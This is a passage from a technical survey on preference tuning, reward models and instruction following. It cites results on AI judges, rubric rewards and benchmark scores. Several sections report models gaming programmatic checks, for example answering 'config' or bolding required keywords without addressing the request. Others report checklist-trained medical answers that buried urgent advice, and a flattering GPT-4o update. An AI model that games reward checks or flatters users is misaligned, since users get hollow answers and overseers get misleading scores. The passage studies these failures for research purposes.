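| Gentler update | 20.1 | 17.1 | 11.3 | 55.6 |

With the standard method, the model's AlpacaEval win rate rose fivefold, but its length-adjusted score rose by only two points, so much of the gain seems to have come from longer answers. The model also lost 12.6 points on IFEval, a drop too large to attribute to chance.

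The gentler method used the same reward model and reached nearly the same Arena-Hard score, but lost only four points on IFEval. The standard method limits each step by ignoring further changes once an answer's probability has moved beyond a set range. The gentler one pulls the model back with a penalty that grows with the square of the change. The size of the loss therefore depended on how strongly the method restrained changes to the model, as well as on what the reward favoured. Under the standard method, scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning also fell by 12% to 16%, so some of the IFEval loss may reflect a general loss of ability.

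Tülu 3, an open model with published training stages, shows the opposite result: direct preference optimisation improved both instruction following and appeal. Pyatkin and colleagues report that its instruction-following scores rose from 72.8 to 81.1 on IFEval and from 20.7 to 25.5 on IFBench, while its score on AlpacaEval, which measures appeal, rose from 12.4 to 33.5. But the preference labels came from GPT-4o, so the result doesn't show what the model would have learned from hurried human labellers.

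Other gains are small. In *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026), six established preference methods raised a model's IFEval score from 52.7% to between 53.5% and 54.9%. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026), direct preference optimisation raised the strict score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 32.4% to 34.0%. The largest of these gains, 2.2 points, is about 12 prompts out of 541. If a tuned model newly passed 46 prompts and newly failed 34, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five. Auditors should count the newly passed and newly failed prompts, not only the net change.

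Tuning can also fail to improve instruction following as much as it could, as happened with some image generators. *IF-CRITIC* (2025) reports that training with Skywork-Reward-V2, a leading general reward model, improved instruction following only marginally, while training with a judge built to check constraints improved it much more.

Preference tuning can improve instruction following, barely change it or seriously damage it, so these results don't support a general claim that tuning is harmful to it. To trace a change to the labels, an auditor would also need to know how often the winning answers in the training pairs met the constraints.

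The auditor should also test the model immediately before and after the preference stage, because other training stages can lower the score. *Beyond the Trade-off* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a tension between reasoning ability and instruction following. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained to reason at length, its score fell from 73.9 to 72.3 on IFEval and from 55.1 to 49.4 on FollowBench, another test of constraints. If a model had both this kind of training and preference tuning, someone who compared only its first and last versions might blame the preference labels for a drop that the reasoning training caused.

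### Two episodes from April 2025

The flattering GPT-4o update described earlier came out on 25 April 2025, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. User approval had influenced its training, through clicks, and had helped to justify its release, through favourable trials. OpenAI says such clicks can favour more agreeable answers.

The episode is good evidence that approval signals can push a model towards appeal that users would not want on reflection. It is weak evidence about instruction following, because a chatbot can flatter the shop owner about the bottle and still keep the description to 98 words. OpenAI's account includes no before-and-after score for following explicit constraints. The company had also changed several things at once, so even the flattery can't be attributed to the clicks alone.

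Earlier that month, Meta launched its Llama 4 models and announced that an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1417 on the Arena leaderboard, which put it in second place. The version people could download was a different one. Arena then said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It published more than 2,000 of that version's contests, and its early analysis suggested that style and tone were important factors. The downloadable version ranked around 32nd when Arena added it to the leaderboard.

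This shows that a developer can offer voters a more appealing variant of a model, and that its leaderboard score may not apply to the version people use. It doesn't show that the variant followed instructions less well, since neither organisation reported comparing the two versions on checkable constraints. The two versions may also have differed in more than style. Researchers could run a small test on the published contests, using a program to pick out prompts with explicit limits and check whether the variant won while breaking them.

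### Can reward models and judges see a broken constraint?

A reward model can protect instruction following only if it scores an answer that breaks a constraint lower than one that complies. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests this using 160 prompts with constraints such as "Answer without the letter u". Each prompt comes with four answers, only one of which complies. The reward model succeeds if it scores that answer highest, and guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

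The 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2 has the best score on the constraints, 66.3%. It picks the on-topic answer 98.4% of the time in another part of the benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a judge, scores 61.9% on the constraints, and most other leading models score between 35% and 55%.

All four answers to a prompt come from the same chatbot, because one chatbot's answers tend to be of similar quality. Malik and colleagues wanted to avoid deciding whether a poor answer that complies is better than a good one that doesn't. Obeying the strictest constraints on wording, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet, often ruined the answer, so they dropped those too. They also checked by hand that compliance hadn't otherwise made the correct answers worse.

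These choices are sensible for testing whether a reward model can detect a breach, but they remove the conflict between compliance and appeal that the two water-bottle descriptions illustrate. A reward model could pass every item in this section and still score the 140-word description higher, because the benchmark never pairs a compliant answer with a much livelier one that breaks the rules. To build the conflict pairs recommended earlier, an auditor can pair a plain, compliant answer from a weak model with an attractive, non-compliant one from a strong model, using only constraints that are real requirements.

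Wen, Niu and colleagues published a harder test, *IF-RewardBench*, in March 2026, arguing that RewardBench 2 was nearing saturation. *IF-RewardBench* has 842 instructions, including long conversations and constraints on style that no program can check. People marked whether each answer met each constraint. One answer ranks above another only if it meets every constraint that the other meets and at least one more.

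Judges must then rank about seven answers to each instruction. The scores below are rank correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement with the human-derived order and 0 means no relation to it:

| Judge | Checking each constraint in turn | Judging whole answers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.755 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.609 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.572 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.519 | 0.456 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.395 | 0.288 |
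| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | – | 0.133 |

If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.609 means ordering about 80% of pairs correctly, and 0.133 means about 57%. So the reward model that led RewardBench 2 on constraints was only slightly better than chance here, and no other dedicated reward model did better. Stronger general models have come out since, but training runs that score millions of answers often rely on a small reward model like this one.

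Judges are much better at recognizing when an answer meets a constraint than when it breaks one. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.85 for constraints met and 0.34 for constraints broken, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. But a judge that approved everything would also score about 0.85 for constraints met on the pooled data, because about 75% of the constraints were met. Before trusting an AI judge, auditors should ask for its score on broken constraints.

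Listing the constraints also helps on the benchmark. All the general models in the table that took both tests did better checking constraints one by one than comparing whole answers. Ren and colleagues found something similar with small reward models. When ranking answers that met between one and five constraints, a Bradley–Terry model had a correlation of 0.49 with people's rankings, compared with 0.61 for a model that scored each constraint separately.

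Wen and colleagues removed pairs of answers that differed greatly in style or writing quality, and pairs where the less compliant answer was better written. Their test therefore leaves out the cases where appeal and instruction following conflict most, as does RewardBench 2.

### Passing the checks without answering

Because programs detect breaches reliably, developers also use them to reward models during training. This can cause the opposite failure, where a model meets the constraints but neglects the request. Pyatkin and colleagues found this when they trained the preference-tuned Tülu model on constraint checks. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6, but its AlpacaEval score fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

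GPT-4.1 also rated how well the answers dealt with the request, without seeing the constraints. On both benchmarks, it rated the model's answers higher before constraint training than after. In an extreme case, a prompt about how a flower shop should set its prices required certain keywords. The trained model repeated words such as "call", "implement" and "shoulder" in bold and never worked out a price.

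A reward model can restore some of the missing incentive to answer the prompt. Pyatkin and colleagues added a bonus for compliant answers that scored highly on a general reward model and a deduction for compliant answers that didn't. AlpacaEval recovered to 31.6 and IFEval still reached 86.1, but IFBench reached only 30, so most of the gain on unfamiliar constraints disappeared.

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, October 2026) found signs of the same problem in frontier models. Three AI judges rated answers to IFBench prompts, and models that met more constraints tended to get lower ratings. All the models tested both with and without constraints answered well without them. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request with an explanation that was rated 9.33 out of 10. When the request also required exactly five numbers,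 the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passed the check but was rated 2.

Some loss of quality is unavoidable, because constraints can rule out better answers. The judges didn't see the constraints, and they rated depth and creativity as well as relevance, so they could mark down an answer for being as short as the user wanted. To measure the effect of the training itself, Yoon and colleagues trained five versions of small open models on constraint checks. On average, the models met the constraints on 44.9% of prompts after training, up from 27.0%, while their quality score fell from 4.51 to 2.96.

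The most telling result is that quality fell by 1.26 points on prompts where a model passed both before and after training. The constraints can't explain this drop, because the model had already met them with a better answer. For example, one prompt asked the model to explain a piece of code without repeating any word more than five times. The original model gave a compliant explanation that scored 7 out of 10, while the trained model answered only "config".

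### Rewarding an answer that fits the request

Yoon and colleagues trace the problem to a missing factor in the reward. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an answer given both the request and its constraints can be split in two:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{request, constraints}) \propto P(\text{constraints} \mid \text{answer, request}) \times P(\text{answer} \mid \text{request})$$

The programmatic check is a proxy for the first factor, but there is no proxy for the second, which is whether the response would be a likely answer to the request on its own. "Config" does perfectly on the first factor but is an unlikely answer to the request.

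Simply rewarding likely answers makes matters worse, because repetitive text is very predictable. When Yoon and colleagues tried it on Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, average length grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens and quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. Their correction, called CALIF, instead rewards a middle range. Before training, the model answers each prompt once with its constraints and once without. The researchers then measure how likely each answer is, per token, as a response to the request alone. These log-probabilities give a lower bound ℓ₀ and an upper bound ℓ₁. If v is the share of constraints that a new answer meets and ℓ is its own log-probability, the reward is:

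$$r = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ v + 0.1 & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } v > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1 \end{cases}$$

Suppose the bounds for the bottle prompt are −1.6 and −1.2. A full description that keeps to both limits and scores −1.4 gets 1.1. "Steel water bottle." scores −5 and gets 1.0. A text that repeats "keeps drinks cold" until it scores −0.7 gets 0, even if it has fewer than 100 words. The 0.1 bonus is small, but training compares answers to the same prompt, so the bonus can determine which of two compliant answers ranks higher.

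With CALIF, the five models met the constraints on 34.6% of prompts, and quality averaged 4.59, slightly above its starting level. The gain in compliance was less than half that from the plain checks. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model could also preserve quality, but on Qwen3-1.7B it then raised compliance only from 22.2% to 23.0%, compared with 28.8% for CALIF. CALIF assumes that the starting model already answers requests well, because it takes its bounds from that model's answers.

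### Putting the content into the checks

Training on a checklist doesn't automatically prevent this failure. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) notes that models rewarded for completing checklists in early experiments sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer. The checks need to cover what the answer should contain.

*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks that ask for a whole document. Most tasks include an outline and attach each constraint to one section. In a document on the ice hockey world championships, for example, the history section must be in German, use the word "tournament" at least three times and trace the event's origins. A program checks the language and counts the uses of "tournament", and an AI judge checks whether the section traces the origins. A model can't get much reward just by repeating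 "tournament" three times, because the same reward also depends on the content.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on these tasks and, separately, on IFTrain, the set of constraint checks that accompanies IFBench:

| Test | Before | Trained on IFTrain | Trained on LIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT's own test | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
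| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

Each kind of training mostly improved the test that resembled it. On AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, which resemble neither kind of training, the differences are too small to be strong evidence. Answer lengths are better evidence. During training on IFTrain, the median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5 and then to 18. By the end, 38% of answers scored at least 0.8 out of 1 with fewer than 30 words. No answers did so under LIFT, where the median stayed above 388 words.

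LIFT's tasks require longer documents, which could explain some of that difference. Goldstein and colleagues therefore also trained on a version without outlines. Its prompts look more like IFTrain's but still include content requirements, and the answers didn't collapse with this version either. The topics still differed from IFTrain's, so the comparison isn't exact.

Attaching constraints to sections also helps the AI judge notice when they are unmet. People had marked 78 of 305 constraints as unmet. The judge caught only 10 of these when given the whole document, but 33 when given just the passage each constraint applied to. It still approved the other 45, so a model could learn which missing content the judge will overlook.

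## Collecting a separate label for each attribute

An overall label can't show whether a labeller who picked the 140-word bottle description overlooked the word limit or didn't mind that the description exceeded it. Separate questions about the limit and the prose can distinguish these cases, provided people can judge each attribute on its own.

### Choosing attributes that can come apart

Separate labels for two attributes are useful only if an output could do well on one and badly on the other. This is true of keeping to the word limit and writing lively prose, since answer A does well on the first and answer B on the second. If a designer can't imagine such a case, the two attributes are probably the same.

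Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation*, asked people to rate pictures on aesthetics, detail quality, match with the prompt and overall merit. They used the ratings to train MPS, one of the reward models tested earlier. Their definition of aesthetics includes clarity, and their definition of detail quality includes whether the whole picture is blurry, so a blurred picture can be marked down on both. Match with the prompt is easier to judge separately because it covers the number, features and position of objects. A picture with the wrong number of apples fails on it however sharp it is.

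The chipmaker NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets for text have a similar overlap. *HelpSteer* (2023) has ratings of helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of 0.94 between correctness and helpfulness, so one rating adds little to the other. None of the five attributes is instruction following. Answer B could earn full marks for correctness and coherence, and its verbosity score would measure its wordiness, not whether it broke the limit. The labeller could count the broken limit only against its helpfulness.

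The list of attributes also depends on how designers ask people what matters. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) counted keywords in the reasons HelpSteer2 annotators gave for their choices and in the values PRISM participants described in a survey. Tone came up in 25.5% of the survey answers but 3.6% of the reasons, and fairness came up in 11.5% and 0.7%, respectively. Directness was more common in the reasons. The annotators had just rated a fixed set of attributes, which may have shaped what they wrote. Even so, reasons for real choices are probably a better starting point than a survey. Designers should then add the prompt's requirements, because annotators won't mention a requirement that a response missed if they didn't notice the problem.

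### Asking questions with observable answers

A question such as "How clear is this image, from 1 to 5?" leaves each labeller to decide what a 3 means. *VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) named each level and turned the levels into yes-or-no questions. For clarity, the four questions are whether the image is very clear, clear, not blurry and not completely blurry. The checklist has 61 questions for images and 64 for videos, and the guidelines give more than ten examples for each judgment.

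Annotators agreed on 89% of the yes-or-no answers, but this figure overstates how closely their judgments matched. Two annotators who rate the same picture "clear" and "ordinary" still give the same answer to three of the four clarity questions. Questions that nearly always get a "yes" also raise the figure. A team should report agreement for each question, corrected for chance.

The answer to a yes-or-no question can still be a matter of taste. The same checklist includes "Is the background beautiful?", and the answers had almost no correlation with which picture people preferred (−0.02). Questions like this need answers from several people, and their disagreement is worth keeping.

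Teams should also keep the original scores, because they need them to apply a cut-off. Zhang and colleagues collected ratings from 1 to 5 but reduced them to which picture won, so a 2 beating a 1 looks the same in their training data as a 5 beating a 4.

### Who or what should answer

Programs should handle anything that can be counted, and people should answer questions of taste. A model can help with questions that require reading but have a right answer, such as whether the description names the bottle's material, but its reliability has to be checked for each question. The VisionReward model was right 86% of the time about whether the main subject was prominent, but only 26% of the time, worse than a coin toss, about whether human hands were essentially correct.

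Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Large Language Models Make Text-to-Image Generative Models Align Better*, used GPT-4V to label an entire dataset, VisionPrefer. GPT-4V scored pictures on prompt-following, aesthetics, harmlessness and fidelity, which here means that objects have the right shape. On two existing datasets, it matched people's choices about 70% of the time, which is similar to how often people agree with one another. Those were overall choices, so checking its prompt-following scores would require human labels for prompt-following alone.

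Another approach is to let people write feedback freely and extract the attributes afterwards. *RLBFF* (2025) describes a model that turned written feedback on chatbot answers into principles, marked each one yes or no, and quoted the passage that supported it. Three volunteers checked 126 samples, and their majority verdict agreed with the model in 88.9% of cases. Labellers can raise points that no designer listed, but if their feedback never mentions a word limit, there is no label for whether the answer met it.

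Ideally, one person judges appeal and another gives the overall verdict, so the halo effect can't carry over between the two judgments. If one person does both, the overall verdict should come last. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators first rated both responses on the five attributes, then chose between them or marked neither as valid, and explained why. But a checklist can change the verdict, as Hosking and colleagues found, so a team that wants to know what ordinary users reward needs a second group of annotators who see no checklist.

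### How the main schemes compare

| Scheme | Attributes | Form of answer | Size | Check on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPS dataset | Aesthetics, detail, match with prompt, overall | 1 to 5 | 918,315 pairs of pictures | Three people per pair; inspectors rechecked 20% |
| VisionReward, images | 18 attributes in five groups | 61 yes-or-no questions | 48,000 pictures, 3 million answers | 89% agreement |
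| VisionPrefer | Prompt-following, aesthetics, fidelity, harmlessness | Scores from GPT-4V | 1.2 million choices | About 70% match with people's overall choices |
| HelpSteer | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity | 0 to 4 | 37,120 responses | One person per response, then two reviews |
| HelpSteer2 | The same five | 0 to 4 | 21,362 responses | At least three people per response |
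| HelpSteer2-Preference | Overall verdict with reasons | Six grades of preference, or neither | 7,118 pairs | Usually three to five people per pair |

For the HelpSteer datasets, Wang and colleagues report how each attribute relates to helpfulness, the closest of the five to an overall verdict. They measure agreement with a kappa statistic, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 is perfect:

| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Agreement in HelpSteer2, first attempt | Agreement in HelpSteer2, final data |
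|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.55 |

Agreement rose partly because the team clarified the guidelines, but also because they kept only the three most similar ratings of up to five and, with their contractor, discarded about half of all annotations. Anyone planning a new dataset should plan for the level of agreement the team got on its first attempt. Agreement on coherence may be better than its kappa suggests, since nearly every response was coherent and kappa tends to be low when answers hardly vary.

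Annotators may have considered length despite the low correlation for verbosity. In the latest release, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), 31% of the written reasons contain a word related to verbosity. Some people may have complained that a response was too long and others that it was too short, which would cancel out in a correlation.

VisionReward shows a different gap between correlation and importance. It uses a separate model, VQAScore, to answer its one question about whether a picture shows what the prompt asked for. The answer had a correlation of 0.30 with people's preferences, hardly more than the 0.29 for whether the picture avoids being fragmented. But when Xu and colleagues fitted a weighted sum to the preferences, the prompt question got a weight of 2.35 and the fragmentation question 0.12. Many questions about quality overlap, so the weight is split among them, while no other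 question covers the prompt.

The weights on all the other image questions add up to 2.24, so a clear yes on the prompt question outweighs every other answer combined, much as 11 points for a pass outweighed any amount of appeal in the earlier score. This no longer holds if VQAScore's answer is a probability, as it usually is, because a picture that partly matches the prompt can then lose to a prettier one that matches slightly less. The prompt question's weight may also be large partly because the scores vary little.

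Xu and colleagues also use the separate scores to choose training pairs. A pair qualifies only if the winner scores at least as high as the loser on every group of attributes. When they chose pairs by total score instead, 1,456 of 5,270 pairs (28%) broke this rule. A video generator tuned on all the pairs chosen by total score got worse at matching its prompts (1.733 before, 1.697 after), while one tuned on pairs that met the rule improved to 1.766. Both generators' total scores rose, but the second's rose more. All these scores came from VisionReward, so an independent check is still needed.

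The rule stops a generator from learning that appeal makes up for ignoring the prompt. But it also removes every pair in which each answer is better in one respect, like the two bottle descriptions, so the model never learns which answer to prefer in such cases.

### When finer labels made a worse reward model

Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, tested whether attribute labels help predict people's overall satisfaction. They used about 5,000 generated pictures that people had rated for use as a phone background, a T-shirt or a slide, and averaged the ratings. One reward model learned directly from the averages. Others first learned up to 12 attributes, such as brightness and whether the objects matched the prompt, then combined them in a weighted sum.

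The direct model predicted new ratings better than the 12-attribute model, which also needed extra labels. In a second test, people compared pictures favoured by each model. They chose the direct model's picture in 25.6% of votes and the other in 24.9%, and were unsure in the rest, so the direct model's advantage in predicting ratings didn't carry over to choosing pictures.

When judging separate attributes, people were unsure which picture was more distorted in 31% of votes, more chaotic in 74% and funnier in 99%. The overall question took 53 seconds on average, while the eight attribute questions took 186 seconds in total, or 3.5 times as long. Answering the eight together might take less time.

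In another experiment, Collins and colleagues generated the overall verdict with a fixed rule based on whether a picture was photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. A model that learned those three attributes now beat the direct model. Adding the other five attributes hardly helped, and a model that learned only those five did much worse. Attribute labels helped when they covered the attributes the verdict depended on.

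AI models supplied the attribute labels in both experiments, so errors in those labels may explain the first result. The first experiment also treated people's overall satisfaction as the right answer, so it can't show whether attribute labels would protect instruction following.

Training a model on annotators' reasons can also help less than expected. Wang and colleagues trained a model to write out these reasons before naming the better response, and it scored 88.1 on RewardBench. The same kind of model scored 90.0 when trained only on which response annotators preferred.

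### Agreeing on attributes, disagreeing overall

MPS correctly predicts people's ratings of each attribute 84% to 85% of the time, but their overall verdicts only 74%. One possible explanation, from *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), is that people see much the same differences but weigh them differently.

Seven people compared chatbot answers in 21 cases where AI judges had disagreed. Two people chose the same overall winner 57.6% of the time, but agreed 92.8% of the time on which answer had more of a given attribute. Agreement would probably be lower on ordinary pairs, because the researchers picked cases where the differences were easy to inspect and asked about only two or three attributes in each.

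The larger part of the study used 21 AI judges and 87 attributes. On pairs of responses that divided the judges, two judges agreed on 49.8% of overall verdicts and 84.3% of attributes. The 84.3% counts only cases where both judges gave a definite answer that stayed the same when the two responses swapped places, which was 19% of the possible comparisons. When the researchers also counted "no clear difference" as an answer, agreement corrected for chance was lower for attributes than for overall verdicts. Agreement also varied by attribute. When judges chose different winners, they agreed 92% of the time on which response was more harmful, but only 64% of the time on which was more factually accurate.

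With those caveats, a team can use the result to diagnose poor agreement. If labellers agree that B is livelier and over the limit but split on which description to publish, the team needs to settle the rule for choosing between descriptions. More training in spotting lively prose won't help. If they disagree about whether B is over the limit, the question or the tool needs fixing.

Separate labels also let a team change how much weight it gives each attribute without collecting new attribute labels. Cao and colleagues kept each AI judge's attribute answers and fitted new weights to the labels in each dataset. Average agreement with held-out labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%.

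### What an overall label still adds

No form lists everything that matters. For example, a bottle description could be short, accurate and lively but still sound like a rival's slogan. A labeller who gives an overall verdict can reject it for that reason, but it would pass if the form covered only whether the description keeps to the limits and how appealing it is.

When two responses had the same helpfulness score, HelpSteer2 annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A five-point scale is coarse, so many of these preferences may be finer grades of helpfulness rather than unlisted qualities. The extra attributes didn't improve performance on RewardBench, where a reward model trained on all five scored 92.4 and one trained on helpfulness alone scored 93.0. In the JudgeProfile data, even when two AI judges agreed on every attribute they had both clearly judged,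 at least 20 in each case, they chose different winners 14.5% of the time.

The weight people give each attribute in an overall label can also change with the situation. Collins and colleagues give the example of someone who wants photorealistic owls for a presentation but not for a fun T-shirt. A fixed weight on realism would be wrong for one of these uses. This may be why retraining the AI judges in JudgeProfile worked better than reweighting their attribute answers for three of the four models tested, when all the training labels were available.

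But an overall label that can reflect qualities missing from the attribute list can also reflect influences that nobody would choose to include. HelpSteer2 annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or people may have favoured whatever they read last. The overall label can't distinguish between these explanations, so it is more useful for checking the attribute list than for replacing it.

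### A form for the water bottle

Here is a form for the two descriptions, with invented answers:

| Question | Who answers | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it within 100 words? | Program | Yes (96) | No (140) |
| Is it free of exclamation marks? | Program | Yes | No (two) |
| Does every claim match the product sheet? | Person, marking each claim | Yes | Yes |
| How appealing is it, from 1 to 5? | Three people who haven't seen the instructions | 2, 3, 2 | 5, 4, 4 |
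| Which would you publish on a page that cuts off after 100 words, or neither? Why? | Another person, last, with the first three results on screen | Chosen | – |

The people who rate appeal don't know about the limits, so they can't mark B down for breaking them. The last person sees the checks but not the appeal scores. If that person chooses B, they almost certainly know that it broke the word limit, and their written reason may explain why they chose it anyway.

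The form keeps the word limit and the exclamation marks apart because only the first is a requirement here. In the next table, "passes" means that a description is accurate and within 100 words:

| Which passes? | More appealing | Overall verdict | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | B | A | The requirement decided, as intended |
| Only A | B | B | The labeller accepted the breach, or A lacks something the form doesn't cover |
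| Only A | A | A | Both attributes favour A, so the choice shows nothing about priorities |
| Only A | A | B | An unlisted quality, or a mistake |
| Both | B | B | Appeal decided, as intended |
| Both | B | A | An unlisted quality, or a difference in taste |
| Neither | Either | Neither | The labeller applied the cut-off |
| Neither | B | B | The labeller treated the requirement as optional |

The first two rows show how labellers weigh compliance against appeal. Suppose 100 pairs fall into these rows and labellers choose the appealing description in 30. If most of the 30 reasons resemble "easy to trim", these labellers don't accept that the limit is strict, and the team should ask the shop owner whether it is. If the reasons are mostly that the plain description never mentions the bottle's size, the form needs a question about what a buyer has to know.

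## Combining separate labels into one training signal

Reinforcement learning needs one number for each output, so a team that has collected separate labels must combine them. Most teams add them up. A sum lets lively prose make up for a broken word limit, just as an overall preference label does. The only improvement is that the team can now see and change how much appeal offsets a broken instruction.

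### Five ways to turn a checklist into a reward

Developers often start from a rubric, a list of criteria for one prompt that a program or an AI judge checks one by one. Suppose the rubric for the water bottle description has seven criteria of equal weight. Three concern whether the shop can use the description: it has at most 100 words, its claims match the product sheet, and it tells buyers what they need to know. The fourth is the ban on exclamation marks. The other three concern the writing: the description sets a scene, suggests an occasion for using the bottle, and describes how the bottle looks or feels.

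Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the usual formula for a weighted sum:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the output meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion. In the experiments, essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. One important and two optional criteria together therefore counted for more than one essential criterion.

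A gate cancels the whole sum when an essential criterion fails:

$$r = g \times \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad g = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every essential criterion holds} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A third method puts the criteria into groups, and a group earns its combined weight $W_k$ only if all its criteria hold:

$$r = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} c_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

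The table applies these three methods to answers A and B and to two other descriptions. The three usability criteria count as essential for the gate. For grouping, those three criteria form one group, the ban on exclamation marks forms a second, and the criteria about the writing form a third.

| Description | Criteria met | Weighted sum | Gate | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: plain, within both limits | 4 of 7 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
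| B: vivid, 140 words, two exclamation marks | 5 of 7 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.43 |
| Vivid, 95 words, one exclamation mark | 6 of 7 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| "Steel water bottle." | 3 of 7 | 0.43 | 0 | 0.14 |

Only the weighted sum puts B ahead of A. Giving the word limit a weight of 3 would reverse that, but adding two more criteria about lively writing would put B ahead again. Grouping the criteria reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the reward still sums across groups. If B had no exclamation marks, it would score 0.57 and tie with A.

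Meta used a relative of the gate for its Llama 2 chat models. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, describe separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, which they combined like this:

$$r = \begin{cases} r_{\text{safety}} & \text{if the prompt is risky or } r_{\text{safety}} < 0.15 \\ r_{\text{helpfulness}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A response with a safety score below the threshold gets no credit for helpfulness. But the formula can rank an unsafe response above a safe one. On an ordinary prompt, a response with a safety score of 0.14 gets 0.14, which is more than a safe response with a helpfulness score of 0.05 gets. The threshold was also a compromise, since 89% of the responses below it on Meta's own test set were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe responses fell below it.

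Even a gate leaves room for some failures, because training maximises an average. A constraint with a learned penalty deals with this by fixing the failure rate instead of the weight. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) used one in *Safe RLHF*, where labellers judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Training then solves:

$$\max_{\text{model}} \; \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \Big( \text{average reward} - \lambda \, (\text{average cost} - d) \Big)$$

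The cost comes from the harmlessness labels, and $d$ is the highest average cost the developer will accept. The penalty λ rises while the average cost is above $d$ and falls while it is below. For the bottle, the cost could be 1 for each description that breaks the word limit, with $d$ set at 0.01. In the earlier comparison of a careful model and a lively one, the penalty would have to reach about 400 to hold failures at 1%, a value few designers would guess. However, the constraint limits only the average, so the 1% of descriptions that fail could all come from one kind of prompt.

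The fifth option is to show a judge the output and the whole list of criteria and ask for one score, usually from 1 to 10. This avoids having to choose weights, but it leaves no record of how much each criterion counted. Gunjal and colleagues got their best overall results with this method when they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions. They found that the weighted sum gave more control but could be brittle. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations that uses criteria written by doctors, the whole-list method scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than training with a judge that had no rubric. A fixed list of general criteria did worse than criteria suited to the prompt.

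### Better scores and worse medical answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests the effect of changing only how developers combine the criteria. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions, mostly with 20 to 30 criteria each, using a weighted sum as the reward. They then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on each question's own checklist, the kind of score that training was meant to raise. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of doctors' criteria not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

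Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0, less than half its starting level.

The trained model's answers were about four times as long, although the training would have looked successful on coverage alone. When told only "My baby has a fever," the model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case, one of which requires that the advice to see a doctor not get lost in a long text. Another answer put the instruction to call an ambulance after more than 2,000 characters.

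The AI judge DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave both scores. It agreed with doctors' verdicts nearly as well as the doctors agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect). When two judges compared answers without seeing any rubric, one preferred the untrained model in 66% of the pairs with a clear winner and the other in 94%. With a judge from the same family as the training judge, the drop was only 8.2 points, so it is more certain that the score fell than by how much.

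### Cheap criteria pay as well as hard ones

The paper attributes the drop to the expected reward from each criterion. Under a weighted sum, the total expected reward is the sum of each criterion's weight times the probability that the model meets it. A correct decision about how urgent a case is can add as much reward as a reminder to drink fluids. The model can add the reminder almost every time, while the decision takes medical reasoning that it can't reliably do, so it learns to add reminders first.

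Grouping changes what a criterion pays. If the model meets each criterion independently with probability $p$, the reward for going from never meeting criterion $i$ to always meeting it is:

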